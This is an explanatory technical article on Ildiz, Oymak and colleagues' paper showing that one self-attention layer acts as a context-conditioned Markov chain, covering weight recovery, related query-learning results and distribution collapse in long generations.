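# "From Self-Attention to Markov Models" by Ildiz, Oymak and colleagues: attention as a reweighted Markov chain

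## How one attention layer can be written as a reweighted Markov chain

*From Self-Attention to Markov Models* shows that, under strong assumptions, a single layer of self-attention, the operation at the centre of most large language models, generates text exactly as a reweighted Markov chain would. Markov chains are a much older and better understood model of random sequences. The reweighting multiplies each of the chain's transition probabilities by how often the candidate token has already appeared, then rescales the results. M. Emrullah Ildiz, Yixiao Huang, Yingcong Li and Samet Oymak of the University of Michigan wrote the paper with Ankit Singh Rawat of Google Research, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024.

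"From Self-Attention to Markov Models" uses this equivalence to derive conditions for recovering a layer's weights from its outputs and to explain why long generated texts tend to repeat themselves. The paper takes no position on AI risk, and its impact statement doesn't single out any societal consequence.

### Tokens, attention and Markov chains

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text, such as words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of size $K$. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce a whole answer.

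Inside the model each token is a vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding. Write $e_i$ for the embedding of token $i$, and $x_1, \dots, x_L$ for the tokens of a text of length $L$. Self-attention blends the embeddings in the text into one new vector. In the paper's model the last token, $x_L$, is the query token, and all the tokens in the text, including the last, are key tokens. The layer gives each position $t$ a score,

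$$e_{x_t}^\top W e_{x_L},$$

where $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix of trained weights. The softmax function then exponentiates every score and divides by the total, which yields positive weights that add up to one. These are the attention weights, and the layer's output is the average of the key tokens' embeddings under them.

A Markov chain is a random process that moves among states, where the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. If the states are $K$ tokens, the chain has a list of $K$ next-token probabilities for each token $i$, and each list adds up to one. A chain fitted to English would often go from "of" to "the", whatever came before "of".

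### The context-conditioned Markov chain

Every weight matrix $W$ defines a chain of this kind. Take token $i$ as the query, score it against each token in the vocabulary once, and apply softmax:

$$\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_j^\top W e_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(e_k^\top W e_i)}.$$

The base chain's transition probabilities from token $i$ are the attention weights that $i$ would produce over a list containing every vocabulary token exactly once.

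Real texts hold some tokens many times and most tokens never. So let $m_j$ be the fraction of positions in the text that token $j$ occupies. Ildiz and colleagues define the context-conditioned Markov chain (CCMC) as the process in which the probability of token $j$ after a text ending in token $i$ is

$$\frac{m_j\,\pi_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\,\pi_{ik}}.$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and the prompt [1, 2, 1], token 1 fills two of the three positions and token 2 fills one, so $m = (2/3, 1/3, 0)$. If the base probabilities from token 1 are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), multiplying them by $m$ entry by entry gives (0.4/3, 0.3/3, 0). Dividing by the sum, 0.7/3, gives (4/7, 3/7, 0).

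In the attention computation, the query is the final 1. Up to a common factor, the exponentiated scores at the three positions are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The first and third scores are equal because those positions hold the same token. The scores sum to 0.7, so the attention weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Token 1 appears at two positions, so its total weight is 4/7, and token 2 has weight 3/7.

Token 3 is the most likely successor of token 1 in the base chain, with probability 0.5, but its probability here is zero. Attention gives weight only to positions in the prompt, and token 3 does not occur at any of them.

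### From weights to chain, and back

Lemma 2.2 of the paper establishes this agreement for every prompt and every $W$. Let the rows of $X$ be the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, $s_X$ the attention weights, $E$ the matrix whose rows are all $K$ embeddings, and $\pi^X$ the CCMC probabilities. Then

$$X^\top s_X = E^\top \pi^X.$$

The left side averages over positions and the right side over the vocabulary. The proof is the grouping step from the example. Occurrences of the same token have the same embedding and therefore the same score, so the total weight on token $j$ is proportional to $m_j \exp(e_j^\top W e_{x_L})$. Dividing numerator and denominator by the sum of exponentials over the whole vocabulary turns each exponential into a base probability. (The printed proof puts entries of $1/L$ in a bookkeeping matrix that should contain ones, but the factor cancels and the lemma still holds.)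 The argument works for any $d$ and any way of turning the model's output vector into a token.

Theorem 2.6 goes in the other direction, from a chain to weights, and it requires restrictions. One obstacle is that many different matrices $W$ produce the same attention. Softmax ignores any constant added to all its inputs, so only the differences between a query token's scores affect its attention. Changing $W$ so that every key's score against token $k$ rises by the same amount therefore has no effect. Let $S_E$ be the set of all weighted sums of matrices of the form $(e_i - e_j)e_k^\top$, each of which picks out one difference between two keys for one query. Any $W$ splits into a part inside $S_E$ and a part perpendicular to it, and Lemma 2.5 shows that the perpendicular part never changes the layer's output.

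If the embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, $S_E$ has $K(K-1)$ dimensions. A Markov chain has the same number of free quantities, because it has $K$ lists of probabilities with $K-1$ free entries each. Theorem 2.6 shows that for every base chain with non-zero entries, exactly one matrix in $S_E$ reproduces that chain on all prompts.

That matrix can be found from the logarithms of the transition probabilities from each token, which are the scores $W$ has to produce. Because the embeddings are linearly independent, the resulting linear equations have a solution. In the simplest case, each embedding is a one-hot vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. $S_E$ is then the set of matrices whose columns each sum to zero, and the column for query token 1 in the example holds the logarithms of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 minus their mean, roughly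 (−0.44, −0.04, 0.48). The solution is unique because any two different matrices in $S_E$ give some pair of tokens different score gaps for some query, so their outputs differ on a prompt that contains the pair and ends in that query. The transition probabilities must be non-zero because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a score that no finite weights can produce.

### The assumptions, set against a current model

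Lemma 2.2 yields a vector, but generating a token requires probabilities. Assumption 2.3, the read-out assumption, is that the embeddings are linearly independent and that the output layer, a $K \times d$ matrix $C$, inverts them, so that $CE^\top$ is the identity matrix. Applying $C$ to the attention output then returns the probabilities $\pi^X$. Ildiz and colleagues describe this assumption as a slightly stronger form of weight tying, the common practice of using one matrix both to embed tokens and to read them out. If the embeddings have unit length and are mutually perpendicular, tying the two matrices satisfies the assumption.

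But $K$ linearly independent vectors need at least $K$ dimensions, so $d \geq K$, and language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens in their vocabulary. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives its larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a hidden dimension of 7,168. NVIDIA's *deepseek_v4.config* page lists a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, about eighteen times as many. For a model built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue* (2026) lists 2,880 dimensions and 201,088 tokens, about seventy times as many.

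For a purely linear read-out, nearly perpendicular embeddings would not work nearly as well as exactly perpendicular ones, although a high-dimensional space has room for very many of them. Two random unit vectors in 7,168 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.012, but more than 129,000 absent tokens each overlap by about that much with the token attention has selected. By a rough calculation, the positive overlaps alone add up to around 600, compared with 1 for the selected token, and the negative overlaps cannot be probabilities.

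Ordinary transformers avoid the problem by applying a second softmax after the read-out, a step that the paper's model omits. A plain softmax would turn the example's (4/7, 3/7, 0) into about (0.41, 0.36, 0.23), making token 3 fairly likely instead of impossible. Without that step, the model samples tokens in strict proportion to attention (sampling-from-softmax is the paper's term), so it can only output tokens it has already received, and a language model built this way could never answer a question in words the question did not contain.

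The other simplifications differ considerably in how restrictive they are. The mildest is that the paper sets the value matrix, which a standard attention head applies to each key token's embedding before averaging, to the identity. The Markov chain form would still hold with a general value matrix if the output layer could undo it along with the embeddings. In practice, the output layer could not do this because heads are narrow. Those in DeepSeek-V4-Pro work with vectors of 512 numbers, far too few for an exact linear read-out of the vocabulary.

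Restricting the model to one head and one layer is a more serious limitation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 128 query heads in each of 61 layers, and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* dates to September 2026, still has 40 layers. From the second layer on, the vector at each position already mixes in information from earlier tokens, so two occurrences of the same word have different vectors and different scores. The grouping step in Lemma 2.2 then fails, and token counts no longer summarise the text. Many of DeepSeek-V4's layers also compress the keys of 4 or 128 neighbouring tokens into a single entry, which then doesn't correspond to any one token.

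Ildiz, Oymak and colleagues call the read-out assumption "rather strong" and suggest ways to loosen it. The most modest is to let $CE^\top$ be a column-stochastic matrix, meaning that each column contains probabilities that sum to 1. Each token that attention selects would then spread its weight over the vocabulary instead of contributing only to its own probability. Suppose that each token in the example keeps 0.9 of its weight and passes 0.05 to each of the other two. The output becomes roughly (0.536, 0.414, 0.05). Token 3 can now appear, but its probability comes entirely from the weight the other tokens pass to it, not from its base probability of 0.5.

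The price is likely to be convexity. Under the exact read-out, the training loss on an observed next token $y$ is

$$-\log m_y - e_y^\top W e_{x_L} + \log \sum_{k} m_k \exp(e_k^\top W e_{x_L}).$$

The middle term is linear in $W$ and the last is convex, so the whole loss is convex and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. The paper's results on recovering the weights depend on this convexity. When several tokens can contribute to the same output, the loss gains a second logarithm of a sum, with a minus sign, and is no longer guaranteed to be convex. Ildiz and colleagues expect that replacing $C$ with a small neural network could also remove this guarantee. They list the realistic case of $d$ much smaller than $K$, and models with several layers, as future work.

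### Adding positions

The CCMC's predictions depend only on the prompt's last token and how many times each token appears. The prompts [1, 2, 1] and [2, 1, 1] therefore give the same predictions, which is unrealistic for a model of language. Transformers avoid this by encoding position. Appendix A of the ICML paper analyzes the original scheme, absolute positional encoding, in which the model adds a fixed vector $u_t$ to the embedding at position $t$. The appendix fixes the prompt length at $L$ and assumes that the output layer maps each position vector to zero ($Cu_t = 0$).

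The score at each position now splits into four parts: token against token, token against position, position against token, and position against position. Exponentiating turns the sum into a product, and the probability of token $j$ after a text ending in token $i$ becomes proportional to

$$b_j\,\pi_{ij} \sum_{t:\,x_t = j} a_t\,v_{t,i}.$$

This formula replaces the CCMC's count of $j$ with a weighted sum over its occurrences. An occurrence at position $t$ has weight $a_t v_{t,i}$, which depends on the position and the query token. The formula also multiplies by $b_j$, which depends on the score of token $j$ against the last position's vector.

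Suppose that the three positions have weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so that recent tokens count more, and that $b_j = 1$ throughout. For [1, 2, 1], token 1 gets 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25 and token 2 gets 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which gives probabilities of 5/8 and 3/8. For [2, 1, 1] the probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5, so they now depend on the order of the tokens. Token 3 still has probability zero in both cases, whatever the position weights, because the sum over its occurrences is empty.

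The extension makes the dimension problem slightly worse. Position vectors that $C$ maps to zero must lie in the $d - K$ dimensions that the read-out leaves over, so non-zero ones require $d$ to exceed $K$. "From Self-Attention to Markov Models" proves in its appendix that a base chain exists for every $W$, but only remarks that the one-to-one correspondence and the learning guarantees would follow by similar arguments. The formula also does not carry over directly to newer models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which use rotary encoding. These models rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so the score between two tokens changes with distance and no longer separates into a base probability and a position weight.

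### Two other ways to join attention and Markov chains

Despite its name, the CCMC is not a Markov chain in the ordinary sense. Reweighting a chain by fixed numbers would produce just another chain. Here the weights move with every token. After [1, 2, 1] the probability of token 1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. If the draw is in fact token 1, the text becomes [1, 2, 1, 1], token 1 now fills three quarters of it, and its probability rises to 2/3. The last token is the same in both cases and the prediction is not, which an ordinary chain forbids. (This feedback is also what lets a few tokens come to dominate a long generation.)

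Probabilists have studied a closely related process, the vertex-reinforced random walk, for decades. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes how it moves between neighbouring points of a network, choosing each next point with probability proportional to the number of times it has already visited that point. This is the CCMC rule with equal base probabilities for all neighbours. Either process becomes Markov if its state includes the running counts, but the number of states is then infinite.

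In the same month as Ildiz and colleagues, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) also connected one-layer transformers with Markov chains in *Attention with Markov*, but there the chain generates the data and the transformer has to learn it. They generate binary sequences with an ordinary two-state chain, which switches from 0 to 1 with probability $p$ and from 1 to 0 with probability $q$, and train a one-layer transformer to predict the next symbol. Their transformer has parts that the CCMC model lacks, including a feed-forward network and a skip connection, which adds the current token's embedding directly to the attention output.

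They prove that the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the chain's true probabilities. Their construction does this without using attention, because the skip connection already carries the only symbol needed to predict the next one. Training led to much the same solution. With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, the attention term was only about 1% as large as the vector it was added to. The transformer therefore imitates a real Markov chain while barely using attention, whereas the model in "From Self-Attention to Markov Models" relies on attention entirely.

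Weight tying has opposite effects in the two papers. Makkuva and colleagues prove that when $p + q$ exceeds 1, tying creates a bad local minimum at which the model predicts the overall frequency of each symbol, regardless of the current symbol. Their tied model reached this minimum with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$. After a 0, it gave the symbol 1 a probability of $p/(p+q)$, about 0.38, instead of the correct 0.5. Without tying, training reached the correct probability. In Ildiz and colleagues' paper, a stricter form of tying removes bad minima altogether. The two results are compatible because the architectures differ, but they suggest that the convexity depends on the layer being simplified and may be lost when the omitted parts are restored.

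Depth also helps. In the revised version of their paper (ICLR 2025), Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues found that transformers with two or more layers consistently developed an induction head, a mechanism that estimates from the text itself which token tends to follow the current one. *Transformers on Markov Data* extends this to chains whose next token depends on the last $k$ tokens, and proves that three layers with a single head are enough to represent the estimate for those chains. Such a mechanism tracks which token followed which, information that the CCMC's frequency vector does not keep.

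## When the attention weights can be recovered from sampled outputs

Every base chain with non-zero entries corresponds to exactly one weight matrix in $S_E$, so anyone who can recover the chain from a layer's outputs can also recover its weights. Ildiz and colleagues ask when the chain can be recovered. Their motive is distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs and can fail if the prompts are too narrow. For example, someone who asks a language model only about medicine and law may learn nothing about how it handles mathematics.

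### Teacher and student

The teacher is a single attention layer with true weights $W^{GT}$. An experimenter draws prompts from a fixed distribution over a finite set, gives them to the teacher and records one sampled next token $y$ for each prompt $X$. The student is a layer of the same form. Maximum likelihood picks the student's weights by minimising the average of

$$-\log P_W(y \mid X)$$

over all $W$ in $S_E$. The search can ignore everything outside $S_E$ because that part of $W$ never affects the output, and Ildiz and colleagues assume that the teacher's weights lie in $S_E$ too. Estimation is consistent if, with unlimited pairs of prompts and next tokens, the fitted weights equal the true ones.

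Even unlimited data may not be enough to recover the attention weights, because the number of different prompts is limited and the outputs for each prompt only reveal the teacher's sampling probabilities for the tokens in that prompt.

The paper also covers cross-attention, in which the last token is the query but not one of the keys. After the prompt [3, 4, 1], self-attention can output 1, 3 or 4, while cross-attention can output only 3 or 4. The CCMC rule is the same except that the frequencies $m$ exclude the last position. Cross-attention is the better place to start because the general condition for recovery is easy to miss in self-attention.

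### What one prompt can settle

Take a cross-attention layer with four tokens, and suppose that the base probabilities from query token 1 are (0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.40). The prompt [1, 2, 1] has keys 1 and 2, so the teacher outputs them with probabilities 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 and 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. For a single prompt, the expected loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so the student learns that token 2 is three times as likely as token 1. It doesn't learn how large either base probability is. (If a key occurs several times, the student can divide out the count.)

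The prompt [3, 4, 1] likewise shows that token 4 is twice as likely as token 3. But a different chain, with base probabilities (0.15, 0.45, 0.133, 0.267), has the same two ratios:

| Keys in the prompt | Output under (0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.40) | Output under (0.15, 0.45, 0.133, 0.267) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.77, 0.23 |

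A third prompt, [2, 3, 1], can separate these chains, which no number of answers to the first two prompts can do. Given this prompt, the teacher outputs token 2 either 60% or 77% of the time, depending on the chain, and a hundred sampled answers would usually show which. The three ratios together put the four base probabilities in the proportion 1 : 3 : 2 : 4, and since the probabilities must add up to one, this determines all four.

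### The co-occurrence graph

The general condition uses one graph, called the co-occurrence graph, for each query token $k$. Its vertices are the $K$ tokens of the vocabulary, and an edge joins two tokens if some prompt ending in $k$ has both among its keys. Ildiz and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.4 that, for base chains with non-zero entries, estimation is consistent if and only if all $K$ graphs are connected, meaning that a path of edges links any two tokens.

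Connection is enough for the following reason. Suppose a chain fits the data perfectly, and each of its probabilities from $k$ is divided by the true one. This quotient must be the same for all keys in a prompt, because the prompt fixes the ratios between their probabilities. Two prompts that share a key must then have the same quotient, and this equality extends along any path, so in a connected graph the quotient is the same for every token. Since both sets of probabilities add up to one, the quotient equals 1 and the fitted chain is the true one.

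If a graph is not connected, its tokens fall into at least two groups with no edge between them. Doubling the probabilities in one group and rescaling the whole list gives a different chain, but the outputs stay the same because the keys in each prompt all come from a single group. If a query token never ends a prompt, its graph has no edges, and the data contain no information about its base probabilities.

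An appendix extends the theorem to chains with some zero entries. A path then counts only if it avoids tokens the teacher can never output for that query, because those tokens cannot serve as links. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so this extension matters more for Markov chains than for attention. Attention has a milder version of the problem when a linking token is rare. If the teacher outputs it once in ten thousand answers, the token still connects the graph, but measuring its ratio to the other tokens takes a very large sample.

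Corollary 3.6 carries the result from chains to weights. Under the read-out assumption, maximum likelihood recovers $W^{GT}$ exactly when all the graphs are connected.

### Why self-attention needs less

In self-attention the query token is always among the keys, so all prompts ending in $k$ share at least the token $k$. The graph is a star with $k$ at its centre, plus isolated nodes for any tokens that never appear in those prompts. It is connected when every token appears in at least one prompt ending in $k$.

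With self-attention, the prompts [1, 2, 1] and [3, 4, 1] are enough to distinguish the two chains in the table. For [3, 4, 1], the keys are now 1, 3 and 4, and the teacher outputs token 1 with probability 0.14 under the true chain and 0.27 under the alternative.

In principle, $K$ prompts could therefore be enough, one ending in each token of the vocabulary and each containing the whole vocabulary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, so this would take 129,280 prompts, each at least 129,280 tokens long.

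When some tokens never appear, the student still learns part of the chain (Corollary 3.5 in the ICML version of the paper). Let $C_k$ be the set of tokens that occur in prompts ending in $k$. The student learns the correct base probabilities of moving from $k$ to the tokens in $C_k$, rescaled to sum to one. If token 4 never appears in a prompt ending in 1, the student learns (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) for the other three tokens and predicts correctly on any prompt that contains only those. The training data give it no information about token 4. With one-hot embeddings and training that starts from zero weights, token 4's score would stay at zero, giving it a base probability of about 0.23 instead of 0.40.

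In the medicine and law example, this means that a student trained on medical prompts and legal prompts, but never a mixture, could still predict the answers to mixed prompts if the two sets end in the same tokens. Mathematical terms that appear in neither set would stay unknown. Predicting the answers to mixed prompts depends heavily on the CCMC's assumption that the base probabilities never change with the surrounding text, which may not hold in a real language model.

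### Why gradient descent finds the true weights

Connected graphs ensure that the best fit is the true one, but an algorithm still has to find it. Although training attention is usually a non-convex problem, the loss here is convex. *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same five authors, had already proved this for the log-loss, under essentially the same read-out assumption and the condition that the next token always occurs in the prompt.

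A convex loss can be flat in some directions, so that many different weights fit equally well. Suppose that a change in $W$ alters the score of each key $j$ by a small amount $u_j$. The curvature of the loss on one prompt in that direction is the variance of $u_j$ when $j$ is drawn from the student's next-token probabilities. This variance is zero only if all the keys in the prompt shift by the same amount. The average loss over all prompts is therefore flat only along changes that shift every token in a connected group equally. In the four-token example, one such change raises the scores of tokens 1 and 2 and lowers those of 3 and 4 by the same amount, which turns one chain in the table into the other.

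If a graph is connected, the only way to change its query token's scores without changing the loss is to shift them all by the same amount, and $S_E$ contains no such shifts. The loss on $S_E$ is then strictly convex, with its single minimum at $W^{GT}$. Gradient descent that starts from $W = 0$ stays in $S_E$ because the increases and decreases in the scores cancel out at each step. With a suitable learning rate, it therefore converges to the true weights (Corollary 3.8).

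The log-loss and the read-out assumption both matter. Li and colleagues also ran gradient descent with a squared loss, and with output layers that only had to give each embedding's own token the highest value. In these experiments, the weights typically ended up closer to a locally optimal solution than to the global one.

### How many answers it takes

With a finite sample, even a convex loss may not reach its minimum at any finite weights. Suppose a prompt has keys 2 and 3, and the teacher answers it five times, choosing token 2 with probability 0.6 and token 3 with probability 0.4. All five answers will be token 2 about 8% of the time. If no other prompts offset this, the likelihood keeps improving as the gap between the two scores grows, so the weights grow without limit.

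Li and colleagues describe this with directed graphs. For each query token, they draw an arrow from every observed next token to the other tokens in its prompt. If arrows lead from $i$ to $j$ but never back, gradient descent drives the weights towards infinity, and in the limit the layer always selects $i$ over $j$ when both are present. Among tokens that can reach each other in both directions, the score differences settle at finite values. In a large enough sample from a teacher with non-zero probabilities, every token in each prompt appears at least once as the next token, so every arrow has a path back and only the co-occurrence graph matters.

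Ildiz and colleagues prove a bound for samples large enough to avoid this problem. Let $\hat W_n$ be the weights fitted to $n$ independent pairs. If all the graphs are connected and $n \geq R_0 K^2$ for some constant $R_0$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$\|\hat W_n - W^{GT}\|_F^2 \lesssim \frac{K^2 \log\frac{n}{K\delta}}{n}.$$

The left side is the sum of the squared errors in the entries of $W$, and the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Apart from the logarithm, ten times as many answers make the bound on the squared error ten times smaller. The proof (Theorem 4.2 and Corollary 4.3) shows that the sample loss stays close to the true loss in a small ball around $W^{GT}$. The true loss curves upwards in this ball, so the sample loss is higher at the ball's edge than at points inside it. Because the sample loss is also convex, the fitted weights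 must lie inside the ball.

The constants depend on the largest embedding norm and, in the bound on the loss, on the length of the longest prompt. Most importantly, they contain $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest curvature of the loss near the true weights. This factor is large when some query tokens are rare, or when the graph is connected only through unlikely tokens.

It also shrinks as the vocabulary grows, so the factor $K^2$ understates how fast the error grows with $K$. With one-hot embeddings, the curvatures in the $K(K-1)$ independent directions of $S_E$ add up to at most 1, so they average at most $1/(K(K-1))$. Standard large-sample theory for maximum likelihood then gives an expected squared error of at least about $K^2(K-1)^2/n$, which grows like $K^4$. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, bringing the total squared error down to 1 would take around $10^{12}$ answers,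 rather than the $10^6$ implied by $K^2/n$ alone.

The bound also requires independent prompts, with one answer from each. Language models normally train on every position of a text at once, and those positions depend on one another. Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, show that this dependence need not waste data. Given $m$ independent sequences of length $T$, the simplest analysis counts each sequence as one data point. They obtain error bounds that improve with the full $mT$, provided that each sequence keeps supplying information as it gets longer. Their examples include attention without the softmax, but not the CCMC. (Whether a single long output of the CCMC keeps supplying information is doubtful, because a few tokens may take it over.)

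The theorems also require the teacher to have exactly the student's form, which is a more serious restriction. The student gives probability zero to any token absent from the prompt, so a single answer containing such a token makes the loss infinite for every choice of weights. The theorems therefore don't apply, even approximately, to distilling a real language model without changes to the student.

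### Learning from chosen queries

Two papers from 2026 recover attention weights with far better access to the model. The learner can submit any sequence of real-valued vectors, not just tokens from a vocabulary, and it receives the real number the layer computes instead of a randomly sampled token. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a single head that outputs the attention-weighted average of $x_i^\top v$, where both $W$ and the vector $v$ are unknown. It shows how to recover both exactly from about $d^2$ queries.

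Their method uses very short inputs. With a single vector the attention weight is 1 whatever $W$ is, so $d$ such queries reveal $v$. Next the learner submits two vectors, $e_j + u$ followed by $e_j$, where $e_j$ is now a one-hot vector and $u$ is any vector with $u^\top v \neq 0$. The softmax over two scores is a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the output is

$$y = v_j + \sigma(u^\top W e_j)\, u^\top v.$$

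The only unknown is $u^\top W e_j$, so inverting the sigmoid gives one linear equation for column $j$ of $W$. For example, with $d = 1$, $v = 2$ and $W = 0.5$, the input (2, 1) produces about 3.245. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 2 gives about 0.622, and applying the inverse sigmoid gives back $W$, about 0.5. Repeating this with $d$ linearly independent choices of $u$ for each of the $d$ columns gives the whole matrix.

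This result needs no read-out assumption and involves no sampling error. Bhattamishra and colleagues also show that order $rd$ queries are enough if $W$ has rank $r$, where $r$ is typically much smaller than $d$. Under extra conditions on the size of the parameters, they recover $W$ approximately from slightly inaccurate outputs, or even from knowing only whether each output is positive.

With several heads, exact recovery of all the parameters is impossible in general. If two heads have the same $W$, they attend to the same vectors, and the output depends only on the sum of their vectors $v$, so splitting that sum differently between the heads gives the same layer.

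*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that this is the only obstacle when the target is the combined pair $(W, v)$ of each head. Kim and Kim merge heads with equal $W$, add their vectors $v$, and drop any merged head whose sum is zero. The remaining $H$ heads can be recovered, up to their order, from $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries of at most $2H + 1$ vectors each.

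The algorithm relies on a fact that also underlies the CCMC: $m$ copies of a vector receive $m$ times the attention weight of one copy, before rescaling. The learner submits one vector $q + u$ followed by $m$ copies of $q$, and subtracts the output for $q$ alone. The result is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{c_h r_h}{m + r_h}, \qquad r_h = e^{u^\top W_h q}, \quad c_h = u^\top v_h.$$

The values of this function at $m = 1, \dots, 2H$ determine the function, and therefore every $r_h$ and $c_h$. They do not determine which head in one set of queries matches which head in another. Extra queries that use sums of the chosen vectors identify the matching heads, because the values of $u^\top W_h q$ for the individual vectors add up to the value for their sum only when they all come from the same head.

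Kim and Kim prove that inputs of three vectors are enough to tell two such layers apart. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) adapts this result to learners that see the layer's full output at every position instead of one number at the last position.

Much of the advantage over learning from sampled tokens comes from seeing exact outputs. If the teacher in "From Self-Attention to Markov Models" returned its full list of next-token probabilities, one prompt per query token would be enough to recover the base chain exactly, provided each prompt contained the whole vocabulary. Being able to choose any input vectors also helps, but users of a commercial language model can normally send only text. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that in this more realistic setting, earlier work on production models recovered only limited parts, such as the width and the embedding matrix.

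Recovering many heads is also extremely sensitive to rounding. With outputs accurate to 180 digits, Kim and Kim recovered every head in all their tests, including layers with 132,096 parameters. They then rounded the outputs to double precision, about 16 digits. For three-dimensional inputs, all the errors stayed below 0.01 in 99 of 100 runs with two heads, in 1 of 100 with four heads, and in none with eight.

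## Why a few tokens come to dominate a long generation

The recovery guarantees assume that each answer comes from a fresh prompt. Ildiz and colleagues also study a single trajectory, which is one long output from one prompt. Often a few tokens come to make up most of the text while the frequencies of the rest fall towards zero, which they call distribution collapse. Some tokens can then become too rare to learn the layer's weights from its output.

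### How a token reinforces itself

Let $n_a$ be the number of times token $a$ occurs in the text so far. After a text ending in token $i$, the CCMC rule makes the odds of $a$ over $b$

$$\frac{\pi_{ia}}{\pi_{ib}} \cdot \frac{n_a}{n_b}.$$

The base probabilities never change, but each time the layer generates $a$, its count $n_a$ goes up by one, which raises the odds of generating $a$ again. Early draws have the largest effect because going from one copy to two doubles the odds, while going from 100 copies to 101 raises them by only 1%.

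Ildiz and colleagues simulated this for 500 steps with six tokens and a random base chain. Their starting prompt, [6], is shorthand for the whole list from 1 to 6. A prompt containing only token 6 could never generate any other token. The first four generated tokens were 5, 6, 5 and 5, and the ten tokens starting at step 100 were all 5s.

In a second run, Ildiz and colleagues kept the same base chain but set every token's probability of following itself to zero. Token 5 could no longer take over alone, because a different token had to follow each 5. By step 100, the text was alternating between tokens 2 and 5.

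Feedback alone doesn't guarantee that one token will dominate, though. If two tokens both have base probability 1/2, each token's chance of coming next equals its current share of the text. This is the Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. Starting from one ball of each colour, the share of either colour converges to a limit that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One run may settle near 0.3 and another near 0.9, but neither colour's share falls to zero.

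### Every token keeps returning

Even when one token dominates, each token occurs infinitely often with probability one if all base probabilities are non-zero and the prompt contains every token (Lemma 5.2 of the paper).

A token $k$ that occurs in a text of length $L$ has a share of at least $1/L$. Let $\bar\pi_k$ be the smallest base probability of moving to $k$ from any token. The chance that $k$ comes next is at least $\bar\pi_k/L$, because the CCMC rule divides by a number no greater than 1. The text grows by one token per step, so the sum of $1/L$ over all steps is infinite.

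The Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, completes the proof. It applies to a series of events whose probabilities are each calculated from what has happened so far. If those probabilities add up to infinity, infinitely many of the events happen, and if the sum is finite, only finitely many do.

The guarantee allows returns to be rare, since the sum of $1/L$ grows only logarithmically. With $\bar\pi_k = 0.05$, the lower bound on the expected number of returns in the first million steps is less than one.

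### The two-token case

Lemma 5.3 gives an actual rate for the simplest biased case. There are two tokens, and token 2, the weak token, has base probability $p < 1/2$ whatever came before. If $S$ of the $L$ tokens so far are weak, the next one is weak with probability

$$\frac{pS}{pS + (1-p)(L-S)}.$$

When $S$ is much smaller than $L$, the weak token's chance of coming next is approximately $\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{S}{L}$. With $p = 0.25$, that is about a third of its current share. If it fills 3% of the text, it has about a 1% chance of being the next token, so on average its share falls.

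Each step multiplies the expected share by about $1 - q/L$, where

$$q = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Over $t$ steps, these factors multiply to roughly $\exp(-q(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1t))$. The sum in the exponent is close to $\ln t$, so the share falls like $t^{-q}$.

For $p = 0.25$, $q$ is 2/3. Up to a constant, the weak token's frequency is 0.01 at step 1,000 and 0.0001 at step 1,000,000. Its count rises from about 10 to about 100 between those steps, so the token keeps appearing even as its share of the text approaches zero. Collapse is much slower when the bias is small. With $p = 0.45$, $q$ is about 0.18, and by the same formula the weak token still makes up about 8% of the text after a million steps.

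### Gaps in the proof, and a way round them

The proof in the paper's appendix is closer to a good heuristic than a complete argument. It replaces the exact probability with the approximation above and treats the result as an upper bound. But the exact probability is slightly larger than the approximation, so this replacement doesn't justify an upper bound.

The approximation also requires the weak token to be rare already. Ildiz and colleagues argue that this must eventually happen because the layer tends to choose token 1 whenever $p < 1/2$. But the layer doesn't always favor token 1. If the weak token makes up 90% of the text and $p = 0.25$, the next token is weak with probability 0.75. Their conclusion still holds because 0.75 is below 0.9, and the same calculation puts the weak token's chance below its share of the text for every share between 0 and 1.

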